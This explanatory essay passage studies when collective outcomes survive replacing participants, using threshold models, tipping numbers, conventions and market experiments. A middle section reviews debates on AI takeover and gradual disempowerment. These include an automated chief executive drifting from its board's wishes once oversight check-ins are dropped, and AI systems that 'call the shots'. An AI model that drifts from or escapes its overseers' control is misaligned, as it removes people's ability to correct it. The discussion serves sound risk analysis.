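The inequality also assumes that the participants are chosen independently of one another. They may still react to one another once they are in place, because those reactions are part of f. In the battery race, the assumption would fail if the same investor picked the management of all three firms. *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs* (Baslingker, 2026) covers a different case, in which a substitute is related to the predecessor, as when a retiring manager picks a successor. The inequality still holds if each pair is exchangeable, meaning that the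 two people would be just as likely to have served in the opposite order. It can fail if they merely have the same distribution. For outcomes on a continuous scale, small changes may then all push in one direction, whereas independent changes would partly cancel.

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, call a player pivotal if that player's actions can change the probability of an outcome by more than some threshold. They proved that the number of pivotal players has an upper limit that does not depend on how many people take part, and that no rule produces more pivotal players than simple majority rule.

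A proof by Gradwohl and colleagues explains why only a limited number of participants can each have a large effect on the outcome when they all choose by flipping fair coins. We code the outcome and each choice as +1 or −1, with +1 as the choice that makes a +1 outcome more likely. If k participants can each shift the probability of the outcome by more than δ by switching, then the product of the outcome and the sum of their choices is greater than kδ on average. But independent choices largely cancel, so their sum is typically only about √k in size, and the average product cannot exceed √k. Therefore kδ is less than √k, so k is less than 1/δ².

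For a shift of 10 percentage points, the limit is therefore 100 people, whether a thousand or a million take part. Majority rule comes fairly close to this limit, since with 63 voters who each flip a coin to decide, every voter can shift the result by about 10 points.

The single replacement test is much less informative in large populations. Even if ten thousand companies made independent decisions on a whim, nearly all would pass it. An economist who found that a hundred random companies were individually replaceable would have learned very little about whether competitive pressure was driving the economy.

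The ceiling can disappear when participants' choices are correlated. If all the voters copy the same newspaper, you can predict the result from one person's vote, so everyone counts as pivotal under the definition that Gradwohl and colleagues use, even though replacing any one voter would change nothing. An investigator who sees only that the outcome varies with a company's actions could make the same mistake, attributing to that company an effect of something that influences the whole industry.

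### A riot without a leader

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied crowds whose members, unlike coin-flippers, respond to one another. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person might wait for 80 others.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter.

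Nobody plans or directs the full riot, and the person with threshold 1 might look like anyone else in the square. The riot still fails the replacement test, because replacing that person with someone slightly more cautious was enough to stop it. The lack of a leader therefore does not show that the participants are interchangeable.

The result depends on whether the substitute is more or less willing to riot than the person replaced. If anyone in the full riot is replaced by someone more willing, all 100 people still riot. But replacing the person with threshold 60 with someone with threshold 61 stops the riot at 60 people. If a random member of the crowd is replaced by someone with a random threshold from 0 to 99, the riot falls short of 100 people just under half the time.

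Replacing the whole crowd is more disruptive. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. Such a crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody willing to start, and a 14 percent chance of containing one such person but nobody willing to be second. Just over half of these crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, and only about 3 percent produce a full riot. Two cities with the same mixture of people could, by chance, have very different histories of rioting.

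Small changes in the mixture can matter just as much when the thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter found that when the average threshold is 25, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes that point.

These crowds are fragile partly because their members follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes join too early, hold back too long or drop out, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. They tested random crowds of 100 at the point where Granovetter had found the jump. Only a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone without errors, but all did within 25 time steps when errors were allowed, because someone usually joined early and bridged the gap between thresholds. In crowds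 of 1,000, this took 10 steps. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict even after 100 steps.

In a large crowd, a slightly more cautious substitute may therefore only delay a riot, whereas in Granovetter's model the same substitute would stop it for good. Neither model establishes how real crowds behave, and Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's article included no empirical tests. But the models show that an investigator needs to know both people's habits and how rigidly they follow them.

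### The tipping number

The tipping number is the fewest simultaneous replacements that change the outcome. For the full riot, it is 1. If A has won the coin vote by 54 to 47, it is 4, because B voters would have to replace four A voters. If A has won by 91 to 10, it is 41.

These figures assume that the investigator can choose whom to replace and that the replacement pool contains B voters. If everyone in the pool supports A, no number of swaps is enough.

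When the outcome depends on chance, the analyst also has to decide what probability counts as a different outcome. In the vote where each person picks A with probability 0.9, A still wins 96 percent of the time if committed B voters replace 40 of the participants before it begins. With 45 replacements, A wins 51 percent of the time, and with 50, less than 1 percent. If a different outcome means that A is more likely to lose than to win, the tipping number is 46. Someone who tried only 10, 20 and 30 replacements would have seen almost no effect and might have wrongly concluded that more replacements would have no effect either.

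Some voting rules can withstand larger groups of committed voters than others. If a million people vote by coin flip and the majority wins, replacing 1,000 of them (0.1 percent) with committed supporters of one candidate can raise that candidate's chance of winning from 50 to about 84 percent. In general, a group of about √n among n voters has considerable influence under majority rule. *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) describes a voting game, devised by Ajtai and Linial, in which a group has no appreciable influence if its size is small compared with n/(log n)², which is far larger than √n when n is large.

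A similar count can measure each actor's responsibility for an outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an actor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that actor. If a candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters have to change sides before a given supporter's vote becomes decisive, so the degree is 1/6. For a vote of 1,001 to 0, it is 1/501.

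In these votes, k + 1 is also the tipping number, so a supporter's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the tipping number. The higher the tipping number, the less responsibility each supporter has.

An available substitute does not by itself reduce a participant's share of responsibility to zero. In the house fire case, removing firm B from the market is the one change needed to make the fire depend on firm A, so k is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, while B's is 0. Chockler and Halpern get the same figures for Suzy and Billy when both throw rocks and Suzy's arrives first. They caution that their measure does not account for intentions or the alternatives open to each person, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

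The degree also depends on which changes the analyst permits. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter who controls a block of votes and a smaller voter both support the winner. If the large voter may split the block evenly, the small voter could become decisive and has a degree of 1/2, even if the block contains 1,000 votes and the small voter has only one. If the block must move as a unit, the small voter's choice never matters. The tipping number also depends on which combinations are permitted.

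### How conventions change

Economists who study social conventions use a count much like the tipping number. In their models, people usually choose what is best for them given what others are doing, but occasionally make a random error. Peyton Young introduced the idea now known as stochastic stability in 1993, as did Kandori and colleagues. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) explains that each of several patterns may be able to persist, but if errors are very rare, the population will spend almost all its time in the pattern most robust to them.

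For example, suppose 100 market traders weigh their goods in either pounds or kilograms. Each week, every trader picks the unit that is likely to bring more business, and kilograms are the better choice if at least 40 traders used them the week before. If everyone uses pounds, the market switches to kilograms only when at least 40 traders use them by mistake in the same week, while switching back takes at least 61 such mistakes. Over a long enough period, kilograms will prevail because it takes more simultaneous mistakes to replace them.

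A pattern's basin of attraction is the set of situations from which a process returns to that pattern. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, used the radius, the smallest number of errors that can take the process out of the basin. The radius is a tipping number for momentary errors, in which the same traders stay but behave differently for a week. It is 40 for pounds and 61 for kilograms.

A large radius can keep a pattern in place for an extremely long time. If each trader makes a mistake one week in a hundred, the market will take about 10⁵² weeks to switch to kilograms by accident. But suppose the market has two halls of 50 traders, each trader looks only at their own hall, and 20 errors are enough to convert a hall. One hall can then switch and stay switched until the other follows. The 40 errors no longer have to happen in the same week, so the expected wait falls below 10²⁷ weeks.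 That is still extremely long, but it illustrates Ellison's finding that change is faster when it can proceed in small steps through stable intermediate states.

When some errors are much less likely than others, stability depends on how likely the errors are as well as how many are needed. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, notes that a smaller basin may be "deeper", because people in it are less likely to make the errors that lead out. The same is true of replacements. An industry that two cautious firms could tip may be very stable if nobody will finance one, and more stable than an industry that needs ten cautious firms but gets several every year.

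The traders also illustrate Critch's point, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, that a whole group can be easier to change than one member. A trader who adopts kilograms alone loses customers, but if all the traders adopt them on the same day, none of them loses customers. Changing a process therefore does not necessarily take more effort when more people have to change.

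### Gradual turnover and recovery

Suppose one of a market's 100 traders retires each week, and each newcomer adopts the unit that most of the others use. After 100 weeks, none of the original traders remain, but the market still uses pounds. If all 100 newcomers had arrived on the same morning with nobody to copy, they might have settled on either unit. The convention can therefore survive a complete change of membership if it is gradual, but may not if it happens all at once. Which case is more relevant depends on how people leave. A company usually loses its staff a few at a time, while an election may replace a whole cabinet in a day.

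Gradual turnover has a different effect if newcomers keep their own habits. Suppose each newcomer insists on kilograms. The original traders keep using pounds for 39 weeks, but once there are 40 newcomers, the remaining traders switch too. Testing any one of the first 39 replacements separately would not have revealed this. Experimenters have measured how large a committed minority must be to cause such a switch, among people and among language models.

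The outcome also depends on how quickly market pressure makes unusual traders leave or conform. This delay is part of the market's recovery time, which is how long a process needs to return to its earlier course after a disturbance. Suppose traders who insist on kilograms lose so many customers that they give up after ten weeks. If one arrives each week, there are never more than ten in the market, and pounds remain in use. If four arrive each week, there are 40 by the tenth week, and the market switches.

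Replacements can therefore add up without being simultaneous if each one happens before the process has recovered from the earlier ones. A process that recovers slowly is more vulnerable to a series of small disturbances, even if it would survive each of them alone. To find the effect of repeated replacements, an investigator has to measure the recovery time as well as the tipping number.

### Unusual substitutes

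A process that can withstand many ordinary substitutions may not withstand a single unusual one. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of a group of people at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No individual or group of any size can gain by leaving. But if one person leaves for some other reason, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2.

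Halpern describes two kinds of robustness. An arrangement is k-resilient if no group of up to k people can gain by deviating from it. It is t-immune if up to t people can deviate, for any reason, without making the others worse off. The bargaining table is k-resilient for every k, but it is not even 1-immune. The bargaining would continue if other people who care only about their own payoff replaced everyone at the table, but a single proud or impatient replacement could end it.

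A process can also depend on unusual participants. On file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, users could download files without offering any, and those who shared risked being sued. Halpern cites studies of Gnutella that found almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, while the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half the responses. Replacing a random user with another would probably have made little difference, but replacing the top 1 percent with typical users could have removed nearly half of what the network provided.

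Testing only with average substitutes would miss both problems. The investigator should try at least one substitute who wants something different from everyone else, and look for participants who already do. Gradwohl and colleagues proved a result that helps somewhat with this search. If the participants are sufficiently independent, an analyst can set aside a limited number of them so that no small group among the rest has much effect on the outcome. That number depends on the size of the groups and how large an effect counts, but not on how many people take part.

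### A profile in place of a yes or no

An analyst can report these measurements side by side. The profile below does this for the battery race, using the same invented figures as before. The outcome is the release of a battery by any firm within two years, which has a 96.8 percent chance if nobody intervenes. The pool contains typical competitors and firms that refuse to race.

| Measurement | Result for the battery race |
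|---|---|
| Single replacement effect | 3.2 points if a typical competitor replaces A; 5.8 to 32.8 points if the new firm refuses to race |
| Joint replacement effect | 3.2 points if typical competitors replace all three firms; 96.8 points if three firms that refuse to race do so |
| Tipping number, if a release must become less likely than not | 2 if the remaining firm relaxes to a 40% chance; otherwise 3 |
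| Range of substitutes tolerated in A's place | Any firm with at least a 17.5% chance of releasing in time, if B and C carry on as before and the threshold is 10 points |
| Recovery time | About a year if investors can sell a cautious firm to one that races; no recovery through a sale if the firm is protected |

A regulator could use this profile to choose between remedies. Replacing one firm's managers would achieve little if the new managers were typical of the industry, but an agreement binding two firms might be enough if the third relaxed in response. The regulator would first need evidence about how the third firm would respond, because its response determines whether the tipping number is 2 or 3.

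## Would the outcome change if every AI system were well aligned?

The longest argument under Critch's post was about whether people would still die out if all the existing AI systems were replaced with ones that do what their owners want, while the companies, boards and governments of the Production Web stayed the same. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, thought this change would prevent most of the danger, and the researcher Carl Shulman agreed. Critch thought competition might still lead to human extinction.

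The result depends on what "do what their owners want" means. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. This definition doesn't require competence, so an intent-aligned system may still be a poor negotiator or forecaster. It also doesn't restrict what owners can want, so if a board wants growth above everything else, a perfectly aligned system will pursue growth.

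### Were the systems aligned to begin with?

Christiano's main objection was that the companies in the story fail their own shareholders, who need food and oxygen like everyone else. He agreed that competition would make companies, including aligned ones, automate and produce as much as possible, but competition does not determine who benefits from what they produce. If the machines can still obtain electricity and build factories while oxygen runs short, aligned machines should put just as much effort into securing oxygen. He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading.

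Critch replied with a story in which an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law makes agreement harder.

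Christiano saw a standard example of misalignment in a system that keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

That arithmetic holds only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them. Suppose each unsupervised decision preserves 99.99 percent of the remaining match between a company's conduct and its board's wishes. After 10,000 decisions, about 37 percent of the match is left. If the board restores the full match after every 100 decisions, it never falls below 99 percent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much work a check-in takes. Another commenter suggested that Critch was picturing a check-in that a small team could do in a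 couple of days, in which case the system would be only slightly misaligned at the start. If a check-in took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

Rohin Shah, summarising the post for a newsletter, wrote that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being very plausible if either became much less severe. Critch agreed. The Production Web may therefore depend on how well aligned the AI systems are, even if it doesn't depend on which company automates first.

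### What it costs to serve people

Some owners of aligned systems might spend part of their wealth keeping people alive and well while their rivals reinvest everything. Critch feared that the rivals would win, but Christiano thought they would win so slowly that it would hardly matter. In his example, someone saves 95 percent in a world where the average is 99 percent, and their share of the economy falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

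The loss is smaller than that if savings rates are shares of income and wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The fraction of the original share that remains is then

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The person keeps about 69 percent of the original share and would lose half of it only after growth of about 28 million-fold. The same formula gives the results for people who save less.

| Share of income saved (average 99%) | Share of the economy kept | Growth in own wealth |
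|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,070-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

Everyone in the table becomes much richer, even the person whose share falls to a hundredth of what it was. People whose share shrinks can therefore survive, provided they can keep what they own. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm when they can't, because of insecure property rights or war between blocs that save at different rates. He added that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than differences in saving move the other way.

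The calculation is less reassuring if people spend a fixed part of their wealth each year, instead of their income. Serving them then costs little only if growth is fast compared with what they consume. Someone who spends 5 percent of their wealth each year while others spend 1 percent loses half their share in about 17 years, whatever the rate of growth. Christiano's figure is therefore right if the economy grows 10,000-fold in those 17 years. If it grows by 3 percent a year, the same growth takes about 312 years, and the person spending 5 percent finishes with less than 3 percent of the wealth they started with.

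Critch accepted that supporting humans would take a very small share of economic output in the long run. He was concerned about the early period, when that share is largest. If food, water and clean air take up half of a small economy's output, they take up only a twentieth once the economy has grown tenfold, but a company has to survive until then.

He also described a way for the rivals to spread without outgrowing anyone. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to put efficient business ahead of those values, and A becomes more productive. B feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop. Each step is too small to make the leaders of A and B meet and agree on limits, but the steps add up. Critch connected this to a suggestion by Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, that groups with unified values may beat groups with mixed values because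 they coordinate better.

Critch's best answer to the savings example is that companies copy each other. With savings rates of 95 and 99 percent, the economy would have to grow about 10²⁵-fold before the lower saver's share fell to a tenth. By contrast, a practice that other companies imitate can take over an industry in a few years. But rivals have to notice that a practice works before they copy it, and if they can see that, regulators probably can too.

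Christiano doubted that the growth-minded parts of different cultures would cooperate. To overwhelm their own societies together, American and Chinese widget makers would have to cooperate better than the two countries do. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business and be selected against. Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but such bargains are ordinary, and Christiano could reasonably ask why only companies that ignore human values would be good at making them.

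### Warnings and bargains

Shulman's argument was about governments. He estimated that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion for the world. Together they hold only about two-fifths of that total, but their real share was probably larger, because the world figure seems to be adjusted for local prices while China's is not. Shulman noted that AI and computing were even more concentrated.

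If each of these powers had an honest AI adviser, the advisers would warn the leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them along with everyone else. The leaders could then force their companies to slow down. They would be few enough to strike a deal, and their countries could lose a lot of efficiency and still stay ahead of smaller ones. Shulman thought the leaders' motives would be more like those that have prevented nuclear war than those behind climate policy, because their own lives would be at stake. The situation could change, he wrote, if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

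Whether aligned advisers help depends on what their owners can agree on. Suppose each of two boards prefers to drop its check-ins whatever the other does, but both would rather have both companies keep them than have both drop them. A system that faithfully serves its board will drop them, so replacing careless systems with faithful ones changes nothing. But if the faithful systems can draw up a contract that both boards trust, the check-ins stay. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that aligned systems could take over designing such agreements. Another commenter asked Critch why several automated chief executives, each seeing the same danger, would not start proposing deals to one another.

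AI systems with good intentions might still have poor judgement. One commenter described a scenario in which leaders hand military decisions to systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation, sincerely persuade their leaders that this is safe, and then fight until nobody can recover. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that bad at the job, and he expected any AI powerful enough to run a war to forecast the risk reasonably well. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other things, and that governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before.

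In 2021, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10 percent or more, meaning that two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humans die out against their will. He gave at most about 3 percent to a single power or system taking over the world. He said he would have given much higher figures three years earlier, and had lowered them because computer scientists had begun to discuss such outcomes more openly and governments were pressing the technology industry. Shulman gave no number in reply. He thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned AI advisers, but that they probably would not, and that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk.

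Three factual disagreements underlie these judgements. Critch expected companies that neglect people to have a larger early advantage, thought selection could work quickly through copying, and doubted that even a few powerful actors would reach a bargain in time. Someone could agree with him on the first two points and still accept Shulman's conclusion, because a successful bargain would stop the race however large the advantage was.

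### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* extended the worry beyond production. It describes how people could lose influence without overtly hostile AI or any single great advance, because institutions that depend less on people gradually stop serving them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts one of its main points, that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive because they needed human labour, and that this limit would disappear if machines did all the work.

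The argument also shifts the focus from survival to influence. In the savings table, the person who saves half their income ends up 105 times richer but holds only a hundredth of their former share of the economy. That is a success if the chosen outcome is survival, but close to complete failure if it is influence over the future. Christiano's calculation is therefore a much better answer to the Production Web than to gradual disempowerment.

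One critic accepted much of the concern about power concentrating in a few hands but doubted complete disempowerment, partly because they thought AI systems would probably be aligned well enough for their makers to prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* added that if assumptions like this were false, the result would be catastrophic in many more situations than the paper covers, so it might be better to work on those assumptions directly. The commenter also wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, but acknowledged some evidence on rentier states, whose governments get revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens.

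Other critics proposed that people could keep an income without jobs if everyone owned index funds or states taxed the AI companies. A defender of the argument replied that a fund tracking such an economy would be hard to build. Both remedies also require institutions that keep paying people who no longer have anything to bargain with. Rentier states are relevant evidence, since some pay their citizens generously without giving them much say.

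The same defender said that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment do not depend on misalignment, if "aligned" means roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves. They would fail if it meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi similarly treats disempowerment as the default result even if each AI is aligned to its user and developer, because people will keep handing over power voluntarily. Much of the dispute is therefore about which kind of aligned system to substitute in the test, since systems that obey their developers may let the process continue. Systems that serve everyone's considered wishes would almost by definition stop it, but nobody knows how to build them.

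Between these extremes is a system that works as an extension of its user and readily accepts correction. One participant argued that such systems would prevent disempowerment because they would strengthen people much as prosthetic legs do. Another was less hopeful about asking a wise AI for help. The AI might agree that its user was losing power and that only a drastic reform of government would help, but then refuse to advise on anything illegal and suggest ways to improve the user's mental health. This is a problem for Shulman's argument because a warning is much less useful to someone who can't act on it, although his advisers were to speak to presidents, who can.

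Another objection was that even if researchers learn how to align AI perfectly, a careful company will still want strong evidence that its particular system is safe, and that evidence may be very expensive. A company that ships its system because it "seems aligned" would then gain an advantage over one that checks. The savings example leaves out this cost, which resembles that of Critch's check-ins but arises before the system goes into use. It would fall on exactly the companies trying to install well-aligned substitutes.

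Jedlička criticised the gradual accounts for neglecting how people interpret what is happening to them. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". This gives some support to Shulman's view, because frightened people may demand controls early. It could equally support Critch's view, since a government convinced that its rivals will race has a reason to race too.

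### What Critch and Christiano say now

Critch has become much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a 35 percent chance that humanity would go extinct after losing control of one of the first highly capable systems. He gave a separate 50 percent chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, his newer name for how the Production Web unfolds. He placed most of the second risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. The new estimates cover slightly different events from the 2021 ones, but that difference can't explain so large a rise.

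Critch's account of the cause had also changed. In his 2021 account, the boards wanted to slow down but couldn't agree how. By 2024 he emphasised people who do not mind if machines replace humanity. He calls this attitude successionism and believes he has seen it in more than 1 percent of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 percent. AI systems that obeyed such people would be aligned with their owners but would still help to end humanity. Replacing every AI with an obedient one would then have little effect, and the owners would have to be replaced instead. Critch proposes protecting industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, so that powerful businesses keep an interest in human survival.

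One reader objected that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. They would still need to agree that extinction was approaching and on what to do about it, and AI might help with both. Critch's theory therefore depends on the minority who don't strongly oppose extinction gaining power as the economy automates. Judging by the savings table, this would be slow if that minority were only slightly more efficient.

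Christiano has also become more worried, but about systems that are not aligned. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In *Driverless* (2026), Wells quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do today.

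This is consistent with what he told Critch, because they were arguing about a world of well-aligned systems. But he now gives competition a larger role. He fears that if a company delayed a powerful system for safety reasons, the system might leak or be stolen, so slowing down carries its own risk. Shulman made a similar point in 2021, writing that the more important coordination problems would probably come earlier, between the humans developing AI. If they are right, competition might stop anyone from building the well-aligned substitutes in time, even though those substitutes might prevent the catastrophe.

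### What evidence would favour each side

As companies automate, we should become able to measure how much serving people slows their growth. Christiano's argument will look stronger if companies that keep human oversight grow nearly as fast as those that drop it. Critch's will look stronger if they grow only half as fast, or if the methods of companies without oversight spread through whole industries before regulators react. It would also help to know whether a board that has gone a year without check-ins can still redirect its AI system, and how long that takes.

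Shulman's prediction is harder to test, because a test requires a crisis or something close to one. The prediction would gain support if several governments received credible warnings from their own AI systems, then accepted limits that slowed their growth and kept to them. If every government believed repeated warnings but none acted on them, that would favour Critch. If the AI systems gave no warning of a danger that outside experts could see, the case would be weak evidence for either side, because the systems would have been either misaligned or not very good at forecasting.

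The most useful evidence on gradual disempowerment would come from countries where wages fall to a small share of national income. If households there keep their incomes through ownership or tax-funded payments, and voters can still remove a government, people can lose their economic role without losing their influence. If the payments last only as long as the government chooses, obedient AI will have protected the people who control it and left everyone else dependent on them.

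## Experiments that replace people in groups and markets

Since the 1950s, researchers have replaced some of the participants in laboratory groups to see what happens. Usually, part of the outcome stays the same and part changes. An outcome can persist because the rules produce it with almost anyone, because newcomers learn it from the people already there, or because the newcomers resemble the people they replace. Experimenters have found examples of all three, sometimes in the same experiment.

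### Traders who bid at random

In a double auction, buyers and sellers can name prices at any time, and a trade occurs when a buyer's bid meets a seller's offer. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in these auctions, who were graduate business students according to a review by Ladley, with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs were an extreme substitute because they had no goals and learned nothing.

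Gode and Sunder measured the market's efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. Efficiency came close to 100 percent when the programs could not sell below cost or pay more than a good's assigned value.

A small invented market helps explain why. Three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $3, and three sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of $2, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $11, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. It doesn't matter who pairs with whom, or at what price, since the price only divides the gain between buyer and seller. The $3 buyer never bids above $3 and the $9 seller never asks for less than $9, so their random bids and offers rarely lead to a trade. Without the limit on losses, these two could trade with each other and waste $6.

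Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. They counted the ban on trading at a loss as part of that structure. One could equally count the ban as a minimum of good sense in the traders, since real markets let people lose money. On that reading, the auction stays efficient with any substitutes who refuse to trade at a loss, which is still a very wide pool.

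Prices were less robust. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can be well away from the level economic theory predicts. They could predict the size of the gap from probabilities alone.

For example, suppose ten sellers each have one unit that cost them $5, and five buyers each value a unit at $10. With twice as many sellers as buyers, we would expect human sellers to undercut one another until the price was close to $5. Random sellers don't undercut one another, so their trades can happen at any price from $5 to $10, and the average is about $7.50 if the bids and offers are evenly spread. Efficiency still reaches 100 percent once all five buyers have bought, because every trade creates the same gain of $5. Replacing people with random traders therefore has a large effect on the price but none on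 efficiency.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, later described simulated markets in similar terms, with some important outcomes robust to how intelligent the traders are and others sensitive to it. Even the robust outcome depends on details of the rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and finds that they depend crucially on a subtle assumption about how the auction runs. This supports the view that the results come mostly from the rules, but "double auction" is too loose a description of which rules produce them.

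### A planted judgement

In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to drift a few centimetres. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif found in the 1930s that people who hear others give exaggerated estimates of the drift tend to give similar estimates, even when the others are working with the experimenter.

*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008), a review, describes how Jacobs and Campbell added replacement to this experiment in 1961. After each set of estimates, they replaced one member of the group with someone new. They continued until all the confederates had gone, and then replaced the people who had replaced them. If each replacement counts as a generation, the exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left. The estimates then returned to those of groups that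 had never had confederates.

This kind of decay happens even if what people see for themselves influences them only slightly. In a hypothetical group of four, everyone starts with the full exaggeration, and a newcomer replaces the longest-serving member each time. If each newcomer copied the average exaggeration of the other three exactly, the exaggeration would last forever. If each takes on only 80 percent of that average, the sixth newcomer has less than half of the original exaggeration and the tenth has less than a third.

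The planted judgement persists after everyone who planted it has left, so it passes a demanding replacement test over a short horizon, but it fails over a longer one. The estimate that groups returned to is more robust, because people's eyes and brains produce much the same illusion. Each newcomer to the dark room had some reason to doubt the planted judgement, whereas newcomers to the market that weighed goods in pounds had no reason to break with that convention.

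Newcomers' willingness to copy can also change. Mesoudi and Whiten report that Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 with instructions that emphasised membership of an organisation, and that newcomers then copied the arbitrary judgement much more faithfully. A company that gives new staff a strong sense of belonging might keep a bad practice longer than a loose group of strangers would.

New norms can also emerge as people pass on a story, even when no confederate is promoting one. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports this result from experiments in which people passed a story along chains of four generations. One story said only that purple berries are poisonous to one of two kinds of creature on an island.

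### Novices among experienced traders

Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003), in *Bubbles and Experience*, tested whether novices would bring price bubbles back to a market where experienced traders had stopped producing them. Six students traded an asset that paid either 0 or 20 cents, with equal chances, in each of ten periods. Its expected value therefore fell from $1 at the start to 10 cents in the last period. Inexperienced traders in such markets often push prices far above this value before a crash, but earlier experiments had found that bubbles nearly vanish by the third market in which the same people trade.

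The six students traded in three markets. Before the fourth, Dufwenberg and colleagues replaced either two or four of them, chosen at random. The substitutes had heard the instructions and practised for two minutes, but had then spent about an hour in another room doing crossword puzzles. The researchers ran five sessions with two substitutes and five with four. The table gives the median fit between prices and the asset's value, where 1 is a perfect match.

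| Traders replaced before market 4 | Fit in market 1 | Fit in market 3 | Fit in market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Four of six | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Prices fitted the asset's value about as well after the swap as before it. The fit after the swap was better than in market 1 in four of the five sessions with each mixture of traders. Before hearing the results, about thirty people at an economics conference guessed what would happen, and all but four expected bubbles with both mixtures.

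The medians do not show that in three sessions prices never matched the value well, even when all the traders were experienced. In one of these sessions, prices rose while the asset's value fell, and the experimenters suspected that some of the students had not understood the market. Five sessions are also too few to establish that novices made no difference, since a test could easily miss a moderate effect. In the published version, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005) wrote that bubbles are "substantially abated" even when experienced traders are in the minority, which is a safer claim than saying that bubbles do not occur.

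The novices did change other things. The average number of trades rose from 86 to 106 when two novices came in, and from 84 to 135 when four did. The novices earned about $6.50 to $7 on average, while the experienced traders earned about $8.50 to $9. In all ten sessions, an experienced trader made the first bid or offer. Many participants said afterwards that experienced traders had tried to exploit the novices, which could explain both the extra trading and the difference in earnings.

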